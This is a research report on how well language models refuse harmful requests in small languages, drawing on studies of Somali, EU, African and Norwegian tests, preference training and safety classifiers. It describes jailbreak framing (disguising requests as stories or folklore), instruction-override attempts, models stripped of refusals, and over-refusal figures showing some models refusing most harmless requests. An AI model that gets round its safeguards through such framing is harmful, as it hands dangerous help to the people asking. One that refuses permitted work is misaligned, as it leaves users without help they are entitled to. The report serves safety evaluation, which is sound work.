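Developers publish their safety results in system cards, which have begun to cover more languages, though not small ones. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, for the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, reports single-request safety tests in English only. The company's 2026 cards cover seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

*Section 8*, an online summary of part of Claude Mythos Preview's card, reports that in April 2026 the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between the seven languages. The subject of the request mattered far more than the language. The model failed on more than a quarter of the requests about illegal drugs, and those failures account for nearly all of its shortfall against an earlier Claude model.

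Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives only figures pooled over the seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In Anthropic's consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones.

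A pooled figure can hide a low score in one language. If each language had the same number of requests and six of them scored 96%, an average of 94.67% would mean the seventh scored about 87%. Nothing suggests this happened, but the card does not rule it out.

Anthropic tests general knowledge in many more languages than it tests safety. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on exam-style questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. A model that answers exam questions in Igbo can presumably understand harmful requests in it too, but the card has no figures on whether the model refuses them.

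The gap researchers found in 2023 seems to have nearly closed for large languages in at least one developer's models. The evidence on small languages comes mostly from older or much smaller models. It is still relevant to Norway because the National Library builds on small open models.

### Four open models in Somali

Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, wrote Somali versions of 100 harmful English requests from two widely used safety tests. The requests fall into seven categories of 10 to 20 each. Dahir sent both versions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always with the same English system prompt, an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.

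Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the 800 answers into refusals, answers that complied with the request, and unclear answers. The unclear answers were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Claude declined to classify 34 answers, so Dahir labelled those by hand.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Tokens per Somali word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 2.20 |
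| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 2.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 2.49 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 2.34 |

These figures are from the revised paper. Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench* results page still shows slightly different ones, including falls from 97% to 7% for Llama and from 97% to 59% for Gemma.

For every model except Gemma, most of the Somali answers that were not refusals were unclear, so Llama's 7% refusal rate does not mean that it helped with the other 93% of the requests. Dahir later added harmless requests as a check, and the models often gave unclear answers to those too. The table therefore shows how often a model clearly refuses in a language it writes badly, not how often it would help a criminal. Gemma refused the most, but its Somali was the most coherent when it did comply.

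Refusal rates differ almost as strikingly between models as between languages. Llama and Gemma both refused every English request, but Gemma refused 60% of the Somali requests and Llama only 7%. Meta and Google could draw on much the same public Somali text, so the 53-point gap must come from something they did differently, such as how much Somali they kept in pretraining, how their tokenizers split words, or which languages their safety training covered.

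Dahir considers whether the tokenizer partly explains the difference. All four models use about 1.09 tokens for an English word and at least twice as many for a Somali one. Gemma splits Somali words the least and Aya the second least, yet Aya refuses the least. Cohere built Aya to handle 23 languages, which do not include Somali. Training a model in many languages evidently does not guarantee refusals in one that the developer left out.

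Dahir tested only four models and so cannot tell which choice made the difference. The result still matters for developers in small countries, who can choose which foreign model to build on but cannot easily create more text. The National Library built Borealis on Gemma 3. The earlier Gemma 2 did best in the Somali tests, but those results may not carry over to Gemma 3.

The study probably overstates the gap somewhat. The English requests come from well-known tests and may have been in the models' training data, but the Somali versions almost certainly were not. Dahir also ran compressed versions of every model except Aya, and compression may damage a model's Somali more than its English. One person translated the requests, checked the judge and labelled the difficult cases, so the study lacks an independent check.

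### The official languages of the EU

Somali differs greatly from Norwegian in grammar, vocabulary and the amount of text available. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) offers a closer comparison. It tested five leading models of the time in all 24 official EU languages, including Danish and Swedish, the nearest large relatives of Norwegian.

Kanepajs and colleagues tested every model in each language with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. They translated the requests with Google Translate and used GPT-4o mini to classify each answer as an acceptance, a rejection or unclear. They then estimated how the chance of accepting a harmful request varied with the language's share of Common Crawl.

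For GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, harmful requests succeeded more often in languages with less text. The estimated slopes were −0.15 and −0.19 respectively, and both were highly significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed no significant relationship.

The table converts the slopes into rates. These rates come from the fitted curves, not from counts in each language, and the conversion assumes natural logarithms, though the paper does not specify the base. With base-10 logarithms, the differences between languages would be smaller.

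| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Harmful requests accepted by GPT-4o | By Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Swedish | 0.68% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Danish | 0.45% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Maltese | 0.0044% | 13.1% | 18.3% |

Danish has about a hundredth as much web text as English, and according to the curves, the two languages differ by three to five accepted requests per hundred. Norwegian, which is not an EU language, is not in the list but probably belongs near Danish. Kanepajs and colleagues classify languages with between 0.1% and 1% of Common Crawl as medium-resource, so Danish and Swedish do not count as low-resource on their scale. Northern Sámi would presumably rank near Maltese or lower.

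Some of the three models without a significant slope also refused many harmless requests, so they were not necessarily better at recognising harm in small languages. According to the fitted lines, in a language with 1% of the web's text, Gemini 1.5 rejected 89% of the harmless requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71%, compared with 37% for GPT-4o and 39% for Mistral Large 2. These requests were deliberately misleading, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but such frequent over-refusal makes a flat line weak evidence that refusals carry over well to small languages.

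### Tests in West Africa and by national institutes

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more recent commercial model, refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna argues that the order of the four Nigerian languages matches how much text each has online, with Yoruba having the most and Igala, which has about two million speakers, the least.

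The design makes it hard to attribute the gap to language. The English requests are blunt, such as asking how to kill someone without being caught. The requests in the other languages disguise the same intent as a story, a historical study or a record of folklore. Such framing is a well-known jailbreak, and it might have worked in English too. Faruna maintains that language is the main factor, but publishes no separate refusal rate for English requests with the same framing.

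The scoring could also have widened the gap. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "can't help" or was shorter than 20 words, so a longer refusal in Yoruba would count as compliance. With only 14 requests per language, each answer moves the rate by about seven percentage points. The benchmark documents one harmful answer in each of the four African languages, so the weakness is real, but its size is very uncertain.

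A larger and more careful test found smaller gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. The participants tested Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. None of the languages was Nordic.

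The full set has 699 requests per language, although only part of it was used for some languages. The requests cover privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked or produced the translations, and human reviewers made the final judgement on whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. This measure is broader than a refusal rate because some requests were harmless and deserved a proper answer.

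On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, but the institutes do not reveal which is which. In both models, every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese fell behind English as well as Kiswahili, so a large supply of text did not guarantee equal safety.

Some large differences don't show up in the averages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of harm, another sign that developers' choices matter. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of these. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring below their best language by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other. Reviewers found that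 in English the models often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway.

### From a language gap to an opt-out

All these studies compare languages with very different amounts of text. English has about 100 times as much web text as Danish and 10,000 times as much as Maltese. An opt-out removes a fraction of the text in one language, so applying these results to opt-outs requires an assumption about how refusal rates change with smaller differences in the amount of text.

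A simple assumption is that each tenfold reduction in text lowers the log-odds of refusal by the same amount:

logit(p) = a + b · log₁₀(N)

Here p is the refusal rate, N is the amount of text and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit is 0 when a model refuses half of the requests and 2.94 when it refuses 95%. Using it keeps the predicted rate between 0 and 100%. If a fraction q of the text disappears, N becomes (1 − q)N, and the logit changes by

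b · log₁₀(1 − q)

The constant *a* and the original amount of text cancel out, so the calculation doesn't require Norwegian's share of the web. It uses only the fraction of text lost, the refusal rate before the loss and *b*.

The Somali results give an estimate of b. Kanepajs and colleagues list no share for Somali, so suppose that it has about as much text as Maltese, a ten-thousandth of the English amount. That is a difference of 4 on the logarithmic scale. Llama refused 7% of the Somali requests, which is a logit of −2.59. It refused all 100 in English, and a rate of 100% has an infinite logit, so the calculation uses 99.5% instead, which gives 5.29. Then

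b = (5.29 + 2.59) ÷ 4 = 1.97

The same calculation gives 1.22 for Gemma, 1.13 for Aya and 1.07 for Qwen. Llama has the steepest slope and so the largest predicted loss. Halving the text lowers its logit by 1.97 × 0.301, or 0.59. The next table shows the effect for Norwegian at three possible starting points.

| Refusal rate before | After losing 6% of the text | After losing half | After losing 90% |
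|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 94.7% | 91.3% | 72.6% |
| 80% | 79.1% | 68.9% | 35.8% |

NorwAI's media partners supplied about 6% of its training text. Losing that share would lower the refusal rate by less than one percentage point, even if refusals fell as steeply with less text as they do for Llama. Losing half the text would matter, especially for a model that already refuses unreliably. Refusals would fall from 95% to 50% only if about 97% of the Norwegian text were removed.

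The same line predicts that Llama will refuse about 97% of harmful requests in German. This fits the result from Wang and colleagues, who used different requests and found that the model answered fewer than 4% of them. For a language with as much text as Danish, the line predicts a refusal rate of 80%. No one has checked this projection, but it is a reason not to assume that a small open model starts at 99% in Norwegian.

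The EU results point to a much smaller effect. Based on GPT-4o's slope, halving the amount of Danish text would raise the share of harmful requests the model accepts from about 7.0% to 7.7%. For Mistral Large 2, the share would rise from 8.5% to 9.6%. Both models are far larger than the Llama model in the Somali test, and the curves include languages similar to Norwegian. The EU results may therefore be a better guide to big commercial models, and the Somali figures to small open ones.

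The estimate from the Somali test depends on several assumptions:

- **The amount of Somali text.** If Somali has ten times more or less text than Maltese, halving the Norwegian text would bring refusals down from 95% to somewhere between 90% and 92%.
- **Web text as a stand-in for training text.** Developers filter the web and add other sources, so a language's share of Common Crawl may differ from its share of what a model learned from.
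- **Average text.** The formula treats every lost word alike, whereas opt-outs mostly remove edited prose.
- **A straight line.** Refusals may hold steady until the amount of text falls below some threshold and then collapse.
- **No other cause.** The calculation blames the entire gap between English and Somali on the amount of text, which almost certainly makes b too large.

An earlier pilot by Dahir, *The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes* (2026), tested Llama-3-8B with 15 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused all 15 in both English and French, 14 in Arabic, 7 in Swahili and none in Somali. Dahir argues from these results that refusals collapse when a model's exposure to a language falls below a certain threshold.

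Refusal rates that follow a straight line in log-odds also seem to drop suddenly when plotted as percentages, because the line becomes a curve that is nearly flat close to 100% and steep around 50%. Fifteen requests per language are too few to distinguish this curve from a true threshold. If there is a threshold, the table overstates the effect on languages well above it, probably including Bokmål, and understates the effect on languages close to it, possibly including Northern Sámi.

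In Somali, Gemma's logit is 3.0 higher than Llama's, about five times the change in Llama's logit from halving the text. If differences between base models were even a fraction as large in Norwegian, a developer could gain more safety by choosing a safer model than it would lose if a major publisher opted out.

### What else differs between languages

A language with little text usually differs from English in other ways that can weaken refusals. An opt-out leaves most of these differences unchanged, so studies that compare languages tend to overstate the effect of withholding text.

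Script is the easiest explanation to rule out for Norwegian, which uses the Latin alphabet with three extra letters. It cannot explain the Somali gap either, because Somali also uses the Latin alphabet. Even with a Latin alphabet, the four models in Dahir's study split 68% to 74% of Somali words into pieces, so a word for a weapon may reach the model as fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. A developer can fix part of this problem by replacing the tokenizer, as NorMistral's developers did for Norwegian.

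**Distance from English** is harder to separate from the amount of text. The three EU languages with the least web text are Maltese, Irish and Latvian, none of which is closely related to English. The languages with the most text are mostly Germanic and Romance. A slope fitted across all of them therefore reflects similarity to English as well as the amount of text. Norwegian is a Germanic language that shares many words and sentence patterns with English, and a newspaper group's opt-out does not change that similarity.

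Vocabulary shared with English can help a model comply with a harmful request. In Dahir's pilot, Llama complied with five of the fifteen Somali requests and misunderstood the other ten. The five it complied with all contained words borrowed from English, such as *kombiyuutar* for "computer", which helped it understand enough to assist. Norwegian also has many English loanwords in computing, which could help a weak model follow a request about hacking. However, a model that knows Norwegian well should also recognise what the request is for.

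Translation quality can bias the results in either direction. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 harmful requests that GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. One was originally a request for ways to take advantage of marginalised groups in business, but the Latvian version meant roughly "how can a business use the advantages of such groups?" GPT-4o recommended hiring a diverse workforce, and the test counted this as a failure.

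The fitted difference between English and Danish is only a few requests per hundred, so an error rate of two in 19 could account for it, though it would not erase a large gap. Machine translation is also likely to be worse in languages with less text, which would make models look less safe in small languages even if they were equally safe in all of them. A bad translation can also make a model look safer, by muddling a dangerous request so much that the model gives a useless answer.

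**The amount of safety data** may be the most important of these differences, but outsiders usually cannot measure it. Developers probably write more safety examples and do more testing in languages with many customers, which also tend to have more text. In 2024, according to Kanepajs and colleagues, OpenAI and Google listed 22 of the 24 EU languages as supported in ChatGPT and Gemini, leaving out Irish and Maltese, the EU languages with the least web text. Weak refusals in Maltese could therefore come from developers' lack of attention as much as from a lack of text.

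Refusals may be weaker in Norwegian because there is too little Norwegian text or because there are too few Norwegian safety examples. Bringing publishers back might help with the first shortage but would do little about the second. Comparing languages cannot show which shortage is responsible when languages with less text also have fewer safety examples.

Garbled answers complicate every figure in the comparison. In an extreme case from the pilot, Llama refused no Somali requests but complied with only a third of them. Asked in Somali to write a program that could make a car crash, it produced a rambling promise to follow "the technology of my clothes". If a study counts only refusals, this answer would score as badly as working code.

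The joint exercise found the same problem in a milder form. Hallucinations and gibberish were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and answers in every language except English and French sometimes mixed in another language. Malay and Cantonese answers drifted into similar languages, and a model with weak Norwegian could easily do the same with Danish or Swedish. A Norwegian reader could still follow dangerous instructions written partly in Danish.

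Automated judges also make errors. Vij and colleagues compared an AI judge with human reviewers and found that they disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but went on to give harmful details. The reviewers also noted that models tended to avoid a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite, so a search for standard refusal phrases would miss some refusals.

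Opt-outs could appear to weaken safety if researchers count refusals, but to improve it if they count harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in a small language, helps with 30 and gives 10 garbled answers. After opt-outs remove much of its training text in that language, it refuses 40, helps with 20 and garbles 40. Refusals and harmful answers have both fallen by a third. Speakers of the language would have a worse assistant, but someone planning a crime would also get less help from it.

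## Safety training in the small language itself

A developer whose model refuses too few harmful requests in Norwegian can look for more Norwegian text or write Norwegian safety examples. Writing examples does not require a newspaper archive. If a few thousand examples are enough, opt-outs matter much less for refusals, because the developer can fix the problem in the last stage of training.

### Training on pairs of answers

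In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce good answers, including refusals. Preference training also uses bad answers. Each example has a harmful request, a preferred answer that refuses it and a rejected answer that complies, and the model learns to favour the refusal.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used form of preference training. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and trains another copy to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

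margin = log(p(refusal) ÷ p_ref(refusal)) − log(p(harmful answer) ÷ p_ref(harmful answer))

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here p is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, and p_ref is its probability under the frozen copy. The margin grows as the refusal becomes more likely than it was at the start and the harmful answer becomes less likely. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model drifts from the frozen copy.

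At the start the two copies are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal ten times more likely and the harmful answer ten times less likely. The margin is then 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.49. But the margin would also be 4.6 if the refusal became half as likely and the harmful answer 200 times less likely. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while the model gets worse at writing a good refusal. This is a particular risk in a language the model already writes badly.

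### Restoring refusals in 12 European languages

RefusEU is a collection of such pairs in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. It includes no Scandinavian language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, who introduced it in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, generated nearly all of it with language models:

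1. A model wrote more than 100,000 requests per language, combining 14 categories of crime with ten styles, such as youth slang or a hypothetical question.
2. Two safety classifiers checked the requests, and the researchers kept those that both judged unsafe.
3. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it with its refusals removed wrote the harmful answers.
4. The classifiers checked the answers too, which left more than 4,000 pairs per language.

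The researchers used 2,889 pairs per language for training, which is fewer examples than NorwAI's students wrote in three weeks. They kept 1,400 requests per language for testing.

Krasnodębska and colleagues then took two Llama 3.1 models that other developers had modified to remove refusals, and trained them with DPO on different selections of the pairs. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The larger languages are the first six in the list above and the smaller ones are the last six.

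| Version | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Trained on English pairs | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on the larger languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Trained on all except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
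| Trained on all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

A few thousand pairs per language were enough to restore refusals. After training on English alone, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%, though part of that improvement may come from having more data, because the full set has 12 times as many pairs as the English one.

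The paper's figures show that the equal mix of 12 languages gave the best results only for the larger model, although the paper states that it did so for both. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model gave more harmful answers in the smaller languages after training on the equal mix than after training on any other selection.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Slovenian pairs alone cut harmful answers in Slovenian from 58.2% to 1.6%. After training on Latvian pairs, 8.1% of answers in Latvian were still harmful, slightly worse than the 6.2% achieved with English pairs. Training on a related language also helped. Harmful answers in Slovak stood at 6.1% after training on Czech pairs, compared with 18.4% after training on Latvian pairs. Danish or Swedish examples might therefore provide much of the safety training Norwegian needs, which would fit the results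 of the safety-pathway study.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the test requests came from the same generator as the training requests, and a model that once refused such requests may relearn to do so more easily than one that never did. However, the smaller model also improved on two outside tests of toxic text, where its rate of harmful answers fell from 18–19% to about 3% or less. The researchers did not test whether the models also refused harmless requests.

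Developers can also try to strengthen refusals without further training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's weights directly. In a test of 313 harmful requests on a model with one billion parameters, the method reduced the number of unsafe answers from 31 to 4 in Vietnamese, but only from 179 to 144 in Bengali. In Hebrew, the number rose from 109 to 115.

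### Why the larger model coped better

The two Llama models differed most in the language of their answers. After training on all 12 languages, the 70-billion-parameter model almost always answered in the language of the request. The smaller model did so only 70% of the time in the less widely used languages, and 47% after training on English alone. A refusal in the wrong language still withholds harmful information, but the user may not understand the reason for it.

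Krasnodębska and colleagues also gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model grade the results from 1 to 5. In the smaller languages, training on all 12 languages made the larger model's writing more fluent, but its score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.15 to 3.31. The smaller model's score fell from 2.05 to 1.71. Both models got worse, but the larger one started high enough to stay useful. Both models' average scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point.

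The most likely explanation is that the larger model already wrote Slovak and Latvian well, so training mainly had to change whether it refused, while the smaller model had to learn when to refuse in languages it could barely write. The researchers did not test this explanation. They did find a workaround for the 8-billion-parameter model, which gave better answers in the smaller languages when a translation model translated the task into English and the answer back. The larger model gained little from this.

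If withheld text leaves a small model with weaker Norwegian, safety training may therefore reduce the quality of its answers more. None of these experiments changed the amount of pretraining text, so they cannot show how large that reduction would be.

### Hausa: when to refuse and how to say it

Lemofouet and colleagues tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B, the model that seemed safe only because it could hardly write Hausa, to refuse in that language. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples and had people correct 3,000 of the translations. The reviewers fixed the grammar and formality, replaced Western organisations with local ones, and restored harmful meaning that the translation had softened.

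The researchers first fine-tuned the model on refusals and then applied DPO, using either the 3,000 checked examples or all 10,000. They tested each version with 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests, and another model, Gemini, graded the answers. Gemini judged every version, including the untrained model, safe on all the harmful requests, so the versions differ only on the other measures. Scores below are out of 100.

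| Version | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness score | Language score for answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, checked examples | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned, all examples | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| DPO added, checked examples | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| DPO added, all examples | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning made the refusals more fluent but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples reduced both problems. The larger set still contained all the checked examples, so this result does not show that quantity matters more than quality. A fair test would compare 3,000 checked examples with the same 3,000 unchecked.

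DPO brought over-refusal back down but also erased the gain in language quality. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this loss of quality to the loss formula, which does not reward good Hausa. They add that many of the uncorrected pairs contained two safe answers, so the model could learn little from comparing them.

However, the DPO versions score almost the same as the untrained model on every measure, and some of their sample answers repeat its wording nearly exactly. This is odd because DPO started from the fine-tuned versions and should have stayed close to them, so a fault in the set-up could also explain the result. In most of the RefusEU experiments, DPO left fluency about the same or improved it. But when the smaller Llama model trained on all the languages except English, its fluency in the smaller languages fell from 2.04 to 1.09 on the five-point scale. DPO can therefore damage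 a model's language, though the Hausa result alone is weak evidence of this.

The researchers conclude that safety training transfers the boundary between safe and unsafe requests more easily than the ability to express it well. Their figures clearly show the language problem, but results from a model judged 100% safe before training can't establish that the boundary transferred. The fine-tuned versions also drew the boundary badly, refusing a quarter or more of the harmless requests. The smaller Llama model is better evidence of transfer, since it stopped giving harmful answers in Slovak, though it often failed to write in Slovak.

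The automated grades should also be read with caution. One harmless question was about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet. The untrained model and both DPO versions answered in Chinese. A fine-tuned version answered in fluent Hausa but described *dahu* as an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated this answer helpful and of high quality.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same confusion between safety and broken language across ten African languages. It scored how well models handled harmful and harmless requests and, separately, how well they wrote, each out of 100.

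| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The judge was another OpenAI model and may have favoured GPT-5.6 Luna. Even so, the strongest commercial models seem to have nearly closed the safety gap in languages with far less text than Norwegian, while small open models have not.

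Fine-tuning helped some of the small models. The collection has about 950 training requests per language and a larger machine-generated extension. After Tiny Aya Earth, a small model, was trained on plain requests and answers, its score for telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8, and many of its broken answers became proper refusals.

If refusing is easier to teach than writing well, missing training text should affect the wording of refusals before it affects their number. A clumsy refusal is good enough when someone asks for a bomb recipe. But someone who writes about suicide needs a clear, kind answer that points to help nearby, and a model with poor Norwegian may not give one while still counting as safe.

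### What translated and synthetic examples miss

Machine-translated safety data keeps the cultural references of the original. One of the Hausa test requests asks how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, an American chain of shops. A model that learns from such requests may refuse them but still fail to recognise a fraud that imitates a local bank.

Translation also changes the tone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by the company Astroware AI on a safety classifier for 46 languages, reports that translation models turned slang and terse internet requests into polished sentences. The models also refused to translate some of the harmful requests, typically 5 to 20% per language. One refusal, in Swahili, ended up in the data labelled as a harmless request. The company added automatic checks, but in Amharic the check on meaning rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations.

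Generating requests directly in the language avoids translation, but the requests may still not sound like those of real speakers. RefusEU's generator was instructed to use youth slang and local dialects for some requests. The researcher who reviewed a sample read English translations, so they could confirm that the refusals did refuse the requests, but not that the slang was real.

Local law is easier to supply as material for safety training. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in their original languages and generated requests that follow or break each rule. Their 13 language settings include Dutch and German but no Scandinavian language. A Norwegian version could start from public laws and regulations, which newspaper opt-outs do not cover.

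Knowledge of local conflicts and institutions can come from people. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on questions from a project involving 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 to invent scenarios for each country, and three native speakers judged whether the scenarios were realistic. The team chose Grok 3 partly because other models lacked up-to-date information about individual countries.

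Licensed newspapers could help fill that gap. Court reports describe how local frauds work, and news articles name the agencies, payment services and drugs that real requests would mention. But the Norwegian agreement covers only articles more than a year old, so the latest scams would be missing. Newspapers also print little slang. Novels contain more in their dialogue, but slang dates quickly and the agreement on books has no funding.

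Writing safety examples requires very little of this text, however. Writers could base several thousand requests on a few hundred articles, whereas pretraining uses billions of tokens. They can also read a newspaper and use its facts, even if its publisher has opted out of AI training. Opt-outs that greatly shrink a pretraining collection would therefore hardly hinder them.

### Separate safety classifiers

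A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels each request or answer as safe or unsafe. The developer can then block harmful requests before they reach the main model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. This can catch harmful requests that the main model fails to refuse, if the classifier works in the small language.

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives scores for recognising toxic requests in English and in a group of other languages. The group score is an average over 30 languages, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Abdullahi and colleagues tested whether classifiers detect when a chatbot breaks a written rule, with both the rule and the conversation in English or in one of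 ten African languages.

| Classifier | Test | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Toxic requests | 93.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Toxic requests | 92.1 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Broken rules | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Broken rules | 97.3 | 78.3 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard do almost equally well in English, so an English score is a poor guide to how a classifier will do in other languages. For conversations in an African language, keeping the rules in English raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 78.3 to 84.9. A Norwegian developer might also get better results with English rules.

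General-purpose models often beat the specialised classifiers. In AfriGuard, nearly half of the classifiers scored 53.1 or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages, while a general model with extra training in those languages scored 90.6. Azime and colleagues also trained a classifier with only 270 million parameters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size, so local training data can apparently make up for much of the difference in size.

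HaloGuard, whose training data includes Norwegian, Danish and Swedish, may be the most relevant classifier for Norwegian. In a group of mostly European languages, its larger version missed 1.3% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless ones. In the Indian languages tested, it wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no separate figure for Norwegian, which may not have been in the test.

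For an early version of the HaloGuard classifier, the developers translated only the harmful training examples. The classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". A Norwegian collection would likewise need both harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Some developers hope to avoid collecting data in each language. *CREST* (2025), for example, describes a classifier trained on 13 large languages and meant to cover 100.

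Classifier errors also affect research, because many studies use classifiers to count harmful answers. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared one classifier with human labels on 50 requests per language and found 100% agreement in Korean but only 70% in Swahili. RefusEU relied partly on PolyGuard, whose test set leaves out Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, so the low rates of harmful answers in those four languages are less certain than they appear.

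A national classifier can focus on what local people need. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish one, built with community labels, that covers hate, vulgar language, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its developers left out disinformation, partly because recognising it requires facts that change over time. A Norwegian classifier that covered disinformation would need current Norwegian news, which publishers can withhold.

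## How safely models behave when tested in Norwegian

Researchers have run several safety tests in Norwegian, mostly on the National Library's Borealis models. Versions of Borealis differ in their base model, newspaper text and safety training, so a result means little unless you know which version it came from.

### The versions of Borealis

Every Borealis model starts from a version of Google's Gemma that already follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests. In the table, "B" stands for billion parameters, and "newspaper text" means text covered by the agreement with Kopinor.

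| Version | Released | Base | Newspaper text | Safety step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B preview | 22 December 2025 | Gemma 3 | None | None |
| 27B preview | 21 January 2026 | Gemma 3 | None | None |
| Open models, 270 million to 27B | 26 May 2026 | Gemma 3 | None | Prompt baking |
| Full models, 270 million to 27B | 26 May 2026 | Gemma 3 | About 10,000 fine-tuning tasks | Prompt baking |
| Borealis 2 preview, 26B | 21 August 2026 | Gemma 4 | 3.5 billion words in continued pretraining, and some in fine-tuning | Incomplete |

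NbAiLab, the library's AI laboratory, warned users of the 4B preview that the model might follow harmful instructions. NbAiLab's *Borealis 27B Instruct (Preview)* (2026) has a similar warning.

The library presented its newspaper-trained models on 10 August. The models learned from newspaper text in fine-tuning as well as pretraining, according to Urke's *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* (2026) and *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) by Sigma2, which provides the computing power. Nygård-Hansen's *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (2026) calls them Borealis 2.0.

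The Borealis 2 preview followed eleven days later and was the first Borealis model to learn from licensed newspapers in pretraining. NbAiLab describes it as an experiment that is "not completely safety-aligned" in one part of the model card and as not safety-aligned in another, so it lacks the full safety step that the May models had. Comparing the two generations therefore can't show how the newspapers affected safety. The incomplete safety step would be the obvious explanation if the preview refused fewer harmful requests than the May models, and Gemma 4 might explain any increase in refusals.

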